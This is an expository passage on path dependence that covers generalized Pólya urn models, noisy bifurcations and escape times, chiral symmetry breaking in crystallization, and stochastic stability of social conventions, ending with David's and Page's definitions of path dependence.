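The share tends to rise where the graph of *f* lies above the diagonal *f*(*x*) = *x*, and to fall where it lies below. In Pólya's urn the graph is the diagonal. In every other case, the difference *f*(*x*) − *x* corresponds to the slope in the landscape. Because of the division by *N* + 1, time effectively runs on the logarithm of the urn's size, so the feedback has about as much time to act while the urn grows from 1,000 balls to 2,000 as while it grows from 10 to 20.

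If *f* is continuous, the share converges with probability 1 to a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose *f*(*x*) exceeds *x* by at least 0.01 throughout some interval. While the share is in that interval, each draw raises it by at least 0.01/(*N* + 1) on average. The sum 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … grows without limit, so these increases must eventually carry the share past the top of the interval. The variance of the random part is at most of the order of 1/*N*² per draw, and those terms add up to a finite total, so late random movements are too small to bring the share back again and again. The share can therefore settle only where the average change is zero.

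What happens at such a point depends on how the graph meets the diagonal.

If the graph of *f* lies above the diagonal to the left of a crossing point and below it to the right, the share tends to move toward that point from both sides. Hill, Lane and Sudderth showed that the share then has a positive probability of converging there. Franchini (2026) adds in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that the urn's starting contents can make some points inaccessible.

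If *f* crosses the diagonal from below, the share tends to move away from the crossing point on either side. Pemantle proved that the share has zero probability of converging to such a point, provided that draws there remain random. Even in an urn with many balls, later random draws can shift the share by a distance of order 1/√*N*. The feedback then pushes it further out, and there is always at least some fixed chance that it never returns. Because this chance recurs at every stage, the share cannot stay balanced forever.

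A graph may also touch the diagonal without crossing it. Suppose it lies above the diagonal on both sides of the point where they touch. The share then drifts upward on both sides, toward the point from below and away from it above. Pemantle proved in 1991 that the outcome depends on the slope of *f* as it reaches the point from the left. If that slope is more than 1/2, the share may approach the point forever without passing it. If the slope is less than 1/2, the share cannot settle there. The distance below the point shrinks like *N* raised to the power *f*′ − 1, where *f*′ is the slope, while the random movement still to come shrinks like *N* to the power −1/2. When the slope is less than 1/2, the distance shrinks faster than the random movement, so some fluctuation eventually carries the share past the point, and the feedback then moves it away.

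The stable shares need not be 0 and 1, or symmetric around one half. Dosi and Kaniovski imagine telephone buyers who avoid a new touch-tone model when hardly any of their friends have one, but also lose interest when nearly everybody does. Suppose, for example, that each buyer asks ten randomly chosen telephone owners and buys the touch-tone phone if two to eight of them have one. Then *f* meets the diagonal at 0, at about 2.5 percent and at about 75 percent. The new phone's share tends toward zero when it is below the 2.5 percent threshold and toward 75 percent when it is above it.

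### Following the majority of three

In a second model, each new buyer picks three previous adopters at random, possibly the same one more than once, and looks at which of two products most of them use. With probability *p* the buyer chooses the majority's product, and otherwise chooses the other one. Franchini credits this model to Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski.

Let *x* be the share of the first product. All three people in the sample use it with probability *x*³, and exactly two do with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*). Together these make 3*x*² − 2*x*³, the probability that the sample has a majority for the first product. The urn function is therefore

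*f*(*x*) = 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

The even split always satisfies *f*(*x*) = *x*. The slope of *f* there is 3(2*p* − 1)/2, which reaches 1 at *p* = 5/6. Below that value *f* crosses the diagonal from above and the even split is the only stable share. Above it the even split is unstable, and two new stable shares appear at

(1 ± √((6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)))/2.

This is the pitchfork again, in a process made of discrete random choices.

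| Chance of following the majority, *p* | Stable shares of the first product |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 31% and 69% |
| 0.90 | 15% and 85% |
| 0.95 | 6% and 94% |
| 1 | 0% and 100% |

At *p* = 0.9 the leading product ends up with about 85 percent of the market, and the trailing one keeps the rest indefinitely. When 85 percent of past buyers use the leader, it has the majority in about 94 percent of samples. Nine tenths of the newcomers who see such a sample follow it, and one tenth of those who see the opposite majority go against it, so about 85 percent of newcomers also choose the leader. Unlike in Pólya's urn, a push away from this share does not last. If an advertising campaign briefly raised the leader to 88 percent, later choices would tend to bring it back.

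As with the two genes, the feedback is positive on both sides of the threshold, since most newcomers copy the majority even at *p* = 0.8. Dosi and Kaniovski also consider buyers who always choose whichever product is less common in their sample, perhaps because they like variety. The feedback is then negative, and the even split is the only outcome.

The threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large urn. At *p* = 0.8, the distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to *N* raised to the power −0.1, so the urn must grow roughly a thousandfold for that distance to halve. A market split 55 to 45 after 100 sales would, on average, still be split about 52.5 to 47.5 after 100,000. Above the threshold, shares also move away from an even split gradually. At *p* = 0.9, the market must grow 32 times larger for a small lead in share to double.

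Nakayama and Mori ran into this problem when they computed how much the first draw still mattered after a million draws. They used a slightly different urn function, whose slope at the even split they varied from 0.8 to 1.2. In theory, the first draw's influence vanishes when there is one stable share and persists when there are two. The computed influence changed smoothly across the threshold between these cases, so they could locate it only by comparing how the influence declined under different settings. A single market history of a few thousand choices is therefore unlikely to show whether a process has two stable shares or a single, weakly attracting one.

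Their model also covers the case where one colour has a built-in advantage. If red gets an extra 2 percentage points of probability at every share, the slope must exceed about 1.14, rather than 1, before a second stable share with blue ahead can exist. Below that value, red wins in the long run whatever happens at the start. Path dependence therefore requires stronger feedback when the options are less evenly matched.

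The size of the urn at the start also matters. Franchini distinguishes an urn that begins with a handful of balls, where early fluctuations determine which stable share it approaches, from one that already holds a fixed fraction of its final number, where the starting share determines it. With *p* = 0.9, a market that begins with three users of one product and two of the other could settle at either stable share. A market that begins with 6,000 users of one and 4,000 of the other will almost certainly move toward 85 percent for the first, because the random movement left in an urn of 10,000 is about twenty times smaller than the existing lead. Predictions based on a 60 percent share should therefore differ greatly depending on how many choices produced it.

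### When weights grow faster than numbers

In Pólya's urn a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to come up. Another family of urns gives a colour with *k* balls the weight *k*^α, so the probability of red is

*f*(*x*) = *x*^α / (*x*^α + (1 − *x*)^α).

The slope of *f* at the even split is α. At α = 1, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is Pólya's urn. If α is less than 1, the share converges to an even split from every starting point that includes both colours. If α is greater than 1, the even split is unstable and the only stable shares are 0 and 1, so one colour's share approaches 100 percent.

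For α above 1, every ball added from some point on has the same colour. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, calls this property monopoly and the weaker one described earlier dominance. Under dominance alone, a colour can fall to a negligible share and still receive occasional new balls forever.

Pemantle describes Herman Rubin's way of seeing why monopoly occurs. Each of the two colours has its own alarm clock. When a colour has *k* balls, its clock rings after a random wait that averages 1/*k*^α, and each ring adds a ball of that colour. The order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the order of draws from the urn.

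With α = 2 and one ball at the start, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time. One clock does so first, when the other has rung only a finite number of times. The urn's sequence of draws is then complete, so the colour with the slower clock never gains another ball. With α = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite. Neither clock rings infinitely often within a finite time, so both colours keep receiving balls.

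One colour can take over from the first draw. With α = 2 and one ball of each colour, if the first draw is red, the chance that the second is also red is 4/5. If the reds continue, the chances for the next draws are 9/10, 16/17 and so on. The product of these factors is about 0.54, so in more than half of all runs the colour drawn first receives every ball added. In Pólya's urn the corresponding factors are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and their product shrinks to zero.

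Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, worked out what happens for a much wider range of weights, including those that lie between linear and clearly faster than linear. Let *F*(*k*) be the weight of a colour with *k* balls, the same for every colour. They found four regimes:

| Weight *F*(*k*) | Example | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
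| grows more slowly than *k* | √*k* | equal shares in every run |
| stays proportional to *k* | *k* | random shares, as in Pólya's urn |
| grows slightly faster than *k*, but the sum of 1/*F*(*k*) is infinite | *k* ln(*k* + 1) | one colour's share approaches 100%, but the others still receive balls forever |
| grows fast enough that the sum of 1/*F*(*k*) is finite | *k*² | one colour receives all balls after some point |

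With more than two colours, the third regime contains states in which one colour makes up nearly the whole urn, a second makes up nearly all the remaining balls, and so on. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call these hierarchical states.

One kind of path dependence can occur in the first regime even though the shares become equal. When α is between 1/2 and 1, each of two colours approaches a 50 percent share, but one eventually takes the lead and never loses it, and which one does so depends on the early draws. Its lead in balls grows in proportion to *N*^α, which is too slow to affect the final shares. Whether this process counts as path dependent therefore depends on whether the question is about market shares or about which firm leads. When α is 1/2 or less, the two colours keep exchanging the lead forever.

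For α above 1, a modest lead in a moderately large urn is close to decisive. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a formula for two equally weighted colours, where the urn starts with *M* + *λ*√*M*/√(4α − 2) balls of one colour and *M* − *λ*√*M*/√(4α − 2) of the other. When *M* is large, the first colour's chance of winning is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *λ*. With α = 2 and 1,000 balls in total, a lead of 509 to 491 gives about an 84 percent chance of a final share of 100 percent, and a lead of 518 to 482 gives about 98 percent. In Pólya's urn, the colour with 509 balls has roughly a 72 percent chance of finishing ahead, and its expected final share is still 50.9 percent.

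These results describe the end of the process, which can take very long to reach. With α = 1.1, a small lead, measured as a share of the urn, doubles only when the urn grows about a thousandfold. Such an urn will eventually have a monopolist, but over any realistic range of sizes its shares will look almost as fixed and arbitrary as those of Pólya's urn. With α = 2, a small lead doubles each time the urn doubles.

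Strong feedback can also override a built-in advantage. Jiang and colleagues make one colour fitter by giving it a higher weight when the numbers are equal. The fitter colour always ends up ahead if α is 1 or less, but if α is greater than 1, the less fit colour has a positive chance of taking everything. They also found that, under this stronger feedback, contests between unequal colours last longer than contests between equal ones. With α = 2 and equal fitness, the chance of a tie later than draw *t* falls in proportion to *t*^(−3/2). With unequal fitness it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t*, since the fitter colour may have to catch up after a poor start.

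Sidorova added balls in batches instead of one at a time, with each ball's colour drawn independently according to the same weights. With α = 1, no colour takes over, however quickly the batches grow. With α above 1 and fairly regular batch sizes, one colour's share always approaches 100 percent. The minority colour can keep receiving balls only if the batches grow extremely fast. For α = 2, it is certain to do so if the total number of balls is squared at each step, because enough balls then arrive at once for some to be the minority colour.

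The other variation links two urns. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) considers a pair in which each urn usually draws according to its own contents, but with some fixed probability draws according to the contents of both together. Below a certain strength of link, the urns can settle on opposite colours, which disproves a conjecture that for α above 1 any link would make them agree eventually. For example, setting the expected changes to zero for α = 2 shows that if each urn uses the combined contents for one draw in ten, one urn can rest at about 95 percent red and the other at about 95 percent blue. A split of this kind remains stable until the combined contents govern about 29 percent of the draws.

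## How chance picks an outcome and how long it lasts

In an urn, each draw moves the shares less than the one before, so an early lead can last simply because later draws are too small to undo it. A lake has no such protection, since storms disturb it as strongly in its hundredth year as in its first. To study chance that never weakens, take the pitchfork equation and add a constant push and a noise term:

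d*x* = (*rx* − *x*³ + *h*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*.

The number *h* is a bias that, when positive, tilts the landscape toward the right-hand valley. The last term is noise. In each short time d*t* it adds a random amount d*W*, scaled by *σ*, with d*W* having mean zero and variance d*t* and being independent of all earlier ones. Suppose *r* is positive, so there are two valleys, and the system starts at *x* = 0, which is the top of the ridge if there is no bias and very close to it if the bias is small.

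### Why the first fluctuations count most

Near the ridge, *x*³ is negligible. With *r* = 1 and *x* = 0.1, it is 1 percent of *rx*. Without that term the equation has an exact solution. A displacement grows by a factor exp(*rt*) in a time *t*, so a push that arrives at time *s* has only the remaining time, *t* − *s*, in which to grow. Adding up all the pushes gives

*x*(*t*) = exp(*rt*) × (the sum of all pushes up to time *t*, each multiplied by exp(−*rs*)).

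The factor in front enlarges the sum without changing its sign, which determines the valley. With *r* = 1, a random kick at time 3 counts about a twentieth as much as an equal kick at the start. Kicks in the first unit of time account for 86 percent of the sum's variance, and those in the first two units account for 98 percent.

The outcome is therefore nearly settled while the state is still close to the ridge top. With *σ* = 0.1 and no bias, the state is typically only 0.18 away from it at time 1, while the valleys lie at 1 and −1. Yet in about 88 percent of runs, the state ends up in the valley on the side it is on at that moment. By time 2 the figure is 96 percent. Later kicks are as large as early ones, unlike later draws from an urn, but the early kicks matter more because they have had more time to grow.

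### Bias against noise

The same sum gives the odds. The constant push *h*, weighted by exp(−*rs*) and added up over all time, contributes *h*/*r*. The random kicks contribute a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance *σ*²/(2*r*). The favoured side wins if the total is positive, and the probability of that is approximately

Φ(*h*√2 / (*σ*√*r*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

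With *r* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a bias of 0.01 gives the favoured side about a 56 percent chance, and a bias of 0.1 gives it about 92 percent. If the noise is ten times weaker, a bias of 0.01 also gives about 92 percent. How much the outcome depends on chance is therefore determined by the ratio of bias to noise.

A process can have a second stable state and almost never end up in it. With *r* = 1, the left-hand valley survives until *h* reaches about 0.385, but at *σ* = 0.1 a bias of only 0.165 sends 99 percent of runs to the right. So showing that a process has two stable states does not show that a given history could easily have ended in the other one.

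The same bias has less effect when *r* is larger, because the system leaves a steeper ridge sooner and the push has less time to add up. A push of *h* gives the same odds as starting a distance *h*/*r* from the ridge top, in the direction of the push, with no push.

This trade-off occurs in reactions of *chiral* molecules, which come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. In *How Fluctuations Control Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Reacting Mixtures of Chiral Molecules*, Silva-Dias and Weber (2026) analysed a reaction in which each form promotes its own production and the two forms destroy each other. An even mixture is then unstable, and the reaction moves to a mostly left-handed or mostly right-handed state. The relative size of the random fluctuations falls as one over the square root of the number of molecules, so in a mixture a hundred times larger, a head start one tenth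 the size gives the same odds. In very small mixtures, the fluctuations overwhelm the pull away from the even mixture, and only the starting mixture affects the odds. A start one fifth of the way from the even mixture to the right-handed state then leads to that state in about 60 percent of runs. Silva-Dias and Weber checked their formula against 50,000 simulated runs for each case.

### Crossing the threshold slowly

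A system seldom starts on a ridge. More often it rests in a single valley until changing conditions raise *r* through zero, which is the bifurcation described earlier. In the 1980s Dilip Kondepudi and G. W. Nelson showed that the speed of this passage affects the odds. If *r* = *γt*, so that *γ* is the speed, the same kind of sum gives the favoured side a chance of

Φ((*h*√2/*σ*) × (*π*/*γ*)^(1/4)).

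While *r* is close to zero, the landscape is almost flat, and the state neither returns to zero nor runs away from it. This period lasts for a time of order 1/√*γ*. A steady push adds up in proportion to the time available, but random kicks partly cancel and add up only in proportion to its square root. A slower passage therefore helps the bias more than the noise. With *σ* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.0001, the odds change as follows:

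| Speed of passage, *γ* | Chance that the favoured side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 72% |
| 0.0001 | 97% |

Making a bias ten times more effective requires a passage 10,000 times slower, but geological time allows very slow passages. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and the weak nuclear force makes the left- and right-handed forms differ very slightly. Kondepudi and Nelson calculated that a bias of that size, acting for about 15,000 years, could determine the winning form with about 98 percent probability. Researchers still dispute whether it did so on the early Earth.

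Researchers have also examined the effect of speed outside chemistry. In *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986) built an electronic circuit that passed from one stable state to two. They supplied noise with a small bias during the passage and measured how often the circuit took each branch, to compare the results with the theory. *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions* (2018), a study of how cells choose their type, also found that slower passages favour the preferred branch more strongly.

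The formula ignores *x*³, so it fails if the passage is too slow. *Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay* shows that *γ* must be large compared with *σ*² for the state to follow the new branches closely. In a slower passage, noise can still carry the state back and forth between the new valleys while the ridge is low, so the first choice can be reversed. In a quick passage with very little noise, the state can stay on the new ridge for some time before it falls, which *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* calls bifurcation delay.

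### Crystals with two mirror forms

Crystallising sodium chlorate is a physical example of the two valleys that a chemist can repeat many times. The dissolved salt has no handedness, but each crystal is either left-handed or right-handed, and a pair of polarising filters shows which. The two forms are equally stable. In 1898 Frederick Kipping and William Pope let 46 solutions evaporate undisturbed and counted 1,571 right-handed crystals and 1,566 left-handed ones, according to *Crystallization of Sodium Chlorate with d-Glucose Co-Solute Is Not Enantioselective* (Alexander, 2008).

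In 1990 Dilip Kondepudi, Rebecca Kaufman and Nolini Singh stirred a sodium chlorate solution as it crystallized. Niinomi's *Emergence and Control of Crystal Chirality via Achiral Precursor in Sodium Chlorate* describes a 100-millilitre beaker at 25 °C with a magnetic bar turning 100 times a minute. In 17 runs without stirring, each beaker produced a mixture of left- and right-handed crystals, with proportions clustered around one half. In 32 runs with stirring, nearly all the crystals in each beaker had the same handedness. The excess of one hand over the other averaged zero across the 32 runs, so each hand predominated about equally often. Physics Today's *Crushing a Solution of Left-Handed and Right-Handed Crystals Breaks Its Chiral Symmetry* (2005) reports that one of the journal's referees promptly repeated the experiment and got the same result.

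The average over all the beakers is close to an even split with or without stirring, so it would not have shown the effect. Runs with still solutions cluster in the middle, while stirred runs form a cluster at each end. Physicists call this *symmetry breaking* because the rule is the same for left and right, but each run ends up favouring one. In the preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), a collection of his papers, Arthur recalls realising that his multiple economic equilibria and asymmetric outcomes had counterparts in physics under other names.

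Kondepudi explains the crystals by positive feedback. In a slowly evaporating solution, the first crystal forms by a rare chance event. Stirring breaks small pieces off it, and these grow into new crystals with the same handedness, taking salt out of the solution. The rate at which crystals form from scratch falls very steeply as the concentration drops, so a crystal of the opposite hand hardly ever forms. Crystals of each hand lead to more of the same hand and suppress the other, as in a scheme for living matter that the physicist Charles Frank had proposed in 1953. In Frank's equations, the difference between the amounts of the two forms grows exponentially from its starting value, just as a displacement from the ridge does.

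Wu, Martin and Tharrington, in *Nucleation and Chiral Symmetry Breaking Under Controlled Hydrodynamic Flows*, repeated the experiment in small dishes. With the stirring bar turning once a second, all 19 dishes were more than 95 percent pure, 7 of them right-handed and 12 left-handed. At 0.7 turns a second, only 3 of 19 dishes were that pure (2 right, 1 left), and the other 16 showed little or no preference. Across 240 dishes stirred at speeds from zero to three turns a second, the change from mixed to pure was gradual.

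The split of 7 to 12 is consistent with even odds, but also with a modest bias. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives a split at least that uneven about 36 percent of the time, and reliably telling a 56 percent chance from a 50 percent chance would take more than 500 runs. Wu and colleagues had some evidence of a bias. Their roughly 100 unstirred dishes produced 2,523 right-handed and 2,872 left-handed crystals, a difference of 349. Independent fair tosses would typically give a difference of about 73. (They describe the surplus as right-handed, which contradicts their counts.) But crystals in the same dish may not be independent, so the significance of this difference is hard to judge.

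Chemists disagree about when the choice occurs. In *Experimental evidence of chiral symmetry breaking in crystallization from primary nucleation*, Viedma prepared ten solutions with far more dissolved salt than they could hold at equilibrium, then suddenly stirred them at about 1,000 turns a minute. Each turned cloudy almost at once with 700,000 to 900,000 crystals. So many crystals forming together should include both hands, but in the samples he examined, all the crystals from the same solution had the same handedness. He concluded that a single mother crystal cannot explain every case. Some researchers Niinomi cites suspect that clusters too small to count as crystals already influence one another's handedness.

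In a later experiment, Viedma came closer to an exactly balanced start. Physics Today reports that he ground an equal mixture of left-handed and right-handed crystals with glass marbles. After several hours, only one hand remained, and which one varied at random. The grinding kept breaking crystals down while others grew, so a small majority of either hand could be amplified.

A bias can also come from outside. Kipping and Pope found that a single seed crystal dropped into a supersaturated solution fixed the handedness of all the crystals that followed. They also reported that dissolved glucose, which is itself one-handed, favoured left-handed crystals by 1,679 to 781 over 25 runs. Chemists accepted this for a century. Alexander repeated the glucose experiment in 86 dishes and counted 624 right-handed crystals and 614 left-handed ones. He notes that Kipping and Pope redissolved their crystals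 and reused the same liquid, so invisible seeds may have carried the result of one run into the next. If so, the 25 runs were not independent, and the apparent effect of glucose came from chance in an early run.

The Soai reaction shows how far feedback can amplify a real bias. It produces an organic compound with two mirror-image forms, each of which speeds up its own production. Alexander reports that when Kenso Soai's group ran the reaction with right-handed sodium chlorate crystals, one form could make up 99 percent of the product, and that left-handed crystals favoured the other form. The crystals and the compound are chemically unrelated, so the crystals' initial influence is probably slight, but the feedback enlarges it.

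### How long the choice lasts

Once the system is in a valley, the same noise that chose the valley can eventually carry it out. Let *U*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *rx*²/2 − *hx* be the height of the landscape, whose downhill slope is the rule of change, and let Δ*U* be the climb from the valley bottom to the ridge. If the climb is large compared with *σ*², the average time before the system crosses to the other valley is approximately

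*T* = 2π/√(*U*″(min) |*U*″(ridge)|) × exp(2Δ*U*/*σ*²).

This is Kramers' formula, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers, where *U*″ is the curvature of the landscape at the valley bottom and at the ridge top. The exponential arises because the system rarely gets high up the slope. Within a valley, the noise and the pull toward the bottom balance so that the probability of being at height *U* is proportional to exp(−2*U*/*σ*²). The probability of being at the ridge is therefore exp(−2Δ*U*/*σ*²) times that of being at the bottom, and crossings are rarer in the same proportion.

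With *r* = 1 and *h* = 0, the climb is 1/4 and the curvatures are 2 and −1, so *T* = 4.44 × exp(1/(2*σ*²)). This is about 1,100 time units at *σ* = 0.3, 1.2 million at *σ* = 0.2, and 2 × 10²² at *σ* = 0.1. Cutting the noise by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, makes the outcome last about a thousand times longer, although selecting it still takes only a few time units.

A failed crossing does not change the chance of a later one, so a system that has spent a million time units in a valley is as likely to leave in the next thousand as one that has just entered it. That chance is about 58 percent for *σ* = 0.3 and less than 0.1 percent for *σ* = 0.2. Whether an outcome counts as lasting therefore depends on the time span the person asking cares about.

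Silva-Dias and Weber found the same pattern in their chemical model. With few molecules, the mixture switched handedness several times in a single simulated run. As the number of molecules increased, switching became rare and then no longer occurred within the simulated time. Strong noise can also make the states themselves less distinct. In a similar model, *Mirror symmetry breaking and restoration* (2009) finds that any noise keeps the stable states from being completely pure.

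### The objection from the very long run

These finite escape times led several economists to question how much history matters. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young asked where a system with lasting noise spends its time in the long run. They called a state *stochastically stable* if its share of that time does not vanish as the noise shrinks toward zero. Often only one of several stable states is stochastically stable.

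The two-valley system shows how. Give it a bias of 0.1, with *r* = 1. The climb out of the favoured valley is then 0.357 and the climb out of the other is 0.158. Starting from zero, some runs fall into the less favoured valley, but they do not remain there forever:

| Noise, *σ* | Runs that first settle in the less favoured valley | Average time before they leave it | Long-run share of time in the favoured valley |
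|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 160 | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 13,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 2 × 10¹⁴ | more than 99.999999% |

At *σ* = 0.2, the average stay in the favoured valley is about 240 million time units, so the process spends nearly all its time there in the long run. Because the process is ergodic, that long-run share does not depend on the starting point or early history.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, both published in 1993, applied this argument to populations of people. In both papers, people usually make the choice with the highest payoff given what others have recently done, but occasionally make a mistake. Suppose 11 villagers must each choose convention A or convention B every day. When two villagers meet, each gets a payoff of 3 if both chose A, 2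 if both chose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Each villager picks the better reply to yesterday's choices, but makes a mistake 1 percent of the time.

A is the better reply when more than 40 percent of the village, or at least 5 of the 11, chose it. If everyone follows B, it takes 5 mistakes on the same day to tip the village to A, which happens about once in 23 million days. If everyone follows A, it takes 7 to tip it back, which happens about once in 300 billion days. Over the very long run, the village therefore follows A more than 99.99 percent of the time. This share grows as mistakes become rarer, because tipping the village to B takes two more mistakes than tipping it to A.

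In such two-option games, the village spends most of the very long run with the convention that is harder to tip out of, which need not be the one with the higher payoff. Suppose instead that A gives a payoff of 3 but only if the other person also chooses A, and B gives 2 whatever the other person does. A is then the better reply only when more than two thirds of the village chose it, so A is easier to tip out of and B prevails in the long run, although everyone would get more under A. If the two conventions are exactly equal, as with driving on the left or the right, the village spends half of the very long run with each.

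The argument is correct, but the waiting times limit how well it applies to real history. The village of 11 that starts with B can expect to keep it for more than 60,000 years. With 101 villagers, the tip to A needs 41 mistakes on one day, and the expected wait is more than 10⁵³ days. Making mistakes rarer strengthens the long-run prediction but lengthens the wait before it applies, as the table for the two valleys also shows. Stochastic stability describes the limit in which time goes to infinity first and the noise then goes to zero. Over any fixed period, weaker noise makes a system more likely to still be in the valley where its early history put it.

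The wait can be shorter when people interact only with their neighbours. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), Glenn Ellison compared such populations with ones in which everybody meets everybody. If the 101 villagers stand in a ring and each responds only to the two people beside them, then with the first set of payoffs, A is the better reply as soon as one neighbour chooses it. Two adjacent villagers who choose A by mistake on the same day therefore give each other reason to keep choosing it, and A spreads outward from them in both directions. Some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in a hundred days. Ellison concluded that history largely determines the outcome in large, uniformly mixed populations, but that the favoured convention can prevail where people deal with only a few neighbours.

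In any particular case, the dispute therefore depends on how the time a system has had compares with the time it needs to escape. Because of the exponential, a 10 percent error in estimating the noise at *σ* = 0.2 makes the estimated escape time too long or too short by a factor of about 10.

### When a choice can be permanent

A choice can last forever only if the chances of reversing it shrink fast enough. Suppose the chance that the system reverses at its *n*th disturbance is 1/*n*, starting from *n* = 2. These chances add up to infinity, and the choice has zero probability of surviving every disturbance. If the chance is 1/*n*² instead, the sum is finite and the choice survives forever in half of all runs. Under noise of constant strength, the chance of escape is the same in every unit of time, so the sum is infinite however small that chance is.

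Abbas (2026), in *Energy-fed commitment*, modeled a system whose valley deepens each time it survives a disturbance. The model uses the same double well, with an initial climb of 1/4. In 20,000 simulated runs without this reinforcement, each disturbance reversed about 29 percent of the remaining runs, a rate that would leave fewer than 2 percent after twelve disturbances. With reinforcement, the first disturbance reversed 28 percent, the fifth about 3 percent and the ninth about one in 8,000. After twelve disturbances, 43 percent of these runs were still in their original valley.

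If the valley could deepen without limit, some runs would keep their choice forever, but Abbas considers unlimited deepening unphysical. If the deepening levels off, every choice is eventually lost, though a choice's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the level at which the deepening stops. In two simulated cases, raising that level by three quarters increased the average lifetime after levelling off from about 27 disturbances to about 350. The simulations assume this kind of reinforcement, so only an experiment could show whether a real material behaves this way.

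An urn can settle permanently even if its valleys do not deepen, because its random steps shrink as it grows. An urn with two stable shares so becomes less and less likely to cross the threshold between them. The long-run argument about conventions therefore does not apply to it, and different runs can stay at different shares forever.

A real process behaves like the urn if old choices keep their weight, and like the noisy landscape if they lose it. If every telephone ever sold influences later buyers, each new sale matters less as the total grows. If people scrap their old telephones and only those in use have influence, the total stops growing, new sales keep their full effect, and a run of unusual purchases can in principle still displace the leading telephone.

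## What path dependence and contingency mean

Under constant noise, the two-valley system eventually loses all trace of its starting point, while an urn with two stable shares can keep the effect of its first draws forever. The economic historian Paul David based his definition of path dependence on this difference. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) calls a process *ergodic* if it can eventually "shake free" of its past, so that the long-run probability of each state is the same whatever happened earlier. A process is path dependent if it is not ergodic, meaning that its own history changes its long-run probabilities.

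As David points out, outcomes can depend on the path even when each step depends only on the current state. In a simple game, a counter starts on the second of four squares in a row. Each turn, a coin toss moves it one square left or right, and it stops for good at either end. It finishes on the left with probability 2/3 and on the right with probability 1/3. If the first toss moves it right, those odds reverse, so the first toss affects where the counter is likely to finish, even though each move depends only on its present square.

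If the counter instead has a 1 percent chance of leaving an end square each turn, then over a very long time it spends about 49 percent of its turns on each end square and 1 percent on each middle one, wherever it began. The game is now ergodic. But someone who watched for ten turns after the counter reached an end would usually see it stay there, just as it did under the earlier rule.

David's definition therefore concerns infinite time. By that standard the two-valley system with constant noise is not path dependent, however long it stays in its first valley. A historian who calls a keyboard or a law path dependent is usually making the weaker claim that early events still matter over some period, and has to state the period.

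### Which parts of the past matter

Scott Page complained that path dependence had become "a trendy way to say that history matters". His *Path Dependence* (2006) replaced the single term with several. A process has *outcome dependence* if the result in one period depends on earlier results or on the date. It has *equilibrium dependence* if the long-run distribution of results depends on earlier results.

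Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so earlier draws affect later ones. But the share of red always approaches one half, because a surplus of red leads to more red draws, which add blue balls. Page gives the settlement of the American West as a historical example. Farmers, ranchers and gold seekers may have determined which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved west even without the gold.

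Equilibrium dependence is impossible if three conditions hold: the process has a finite number of states, the probabilities of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Page calls this result the Ergodic Theorem and thinks that students of history neglect it. Anyone who claims that an event changed the long run should be able to say which condition fails. The third fails in the game with permanent end squares, because the counter cannot leave the ends. The first fails in Pólya's urn, because the urn keeps growing and so has infinitely many possible states. Page adds that a finite process may have so many states that its predicted long run is too distant to be meaningful.

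He also distinguishes processes by whether the order of events matters. In Pólya's urn it does not, since only the number of draws of each colour affects the next draw. Page contrasts it with an urn in which the influence of each draw keeps doubling. After three draws, this urn has gained four balls of the first colour drawn, two of the second and one of the third. Both urns start with one red and one blue ball:

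| First three draws | Chance of red next, Pólya's urn | Chance of red next, doubling urn |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue | 3/5 | 7/9 |
| red, blue, red | 3/5 | 6/9 |
| blue, red, red | 3/5 | 4/9 |

In the long run, the first draw sets the colour of about half the balls in the doubling urn, and the second draw that of about a quarter. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events can matter, and calls the others "phat-dependent" ("phat" is an anagram of "path"). A juror's vote is phat-dependent if it depends only on how many others have already voted guilty, and path dependent if it also depends on who spoke first. Pólya's urn, the textbook example of path dependence, is only phat-dependent in Page's terms, although it is path dependent under David's definition. "Order dependence" would be a clearer name for Page's narrower property.

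Sometimes only the early part of a history affects the outcome. One of Page's urns starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball is put back after it is drawn. Once the same colour has come up three times in a row, the other ball is removed for good. This happens after seven draws on average, and later draws can't change the outcome.

A process can depend only on its recent past and still become permanently locked into one outcome. Suppose an urn holds five red and five blue balls, and after each draw a new ball of the drawn colour replaces the oldest. Each draw depends only on the ten newest balls, but sooner or later all ten have the same colour, and after that the colour can never change.

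### Increasing returns and path dependence

Page uses urn models to show that neither path dependence nor increasing returns implies the other, though many writers assume they go together. In these models, he defines increasing returns to mean that drawing any colour makes the same colour more likely on the next draw.

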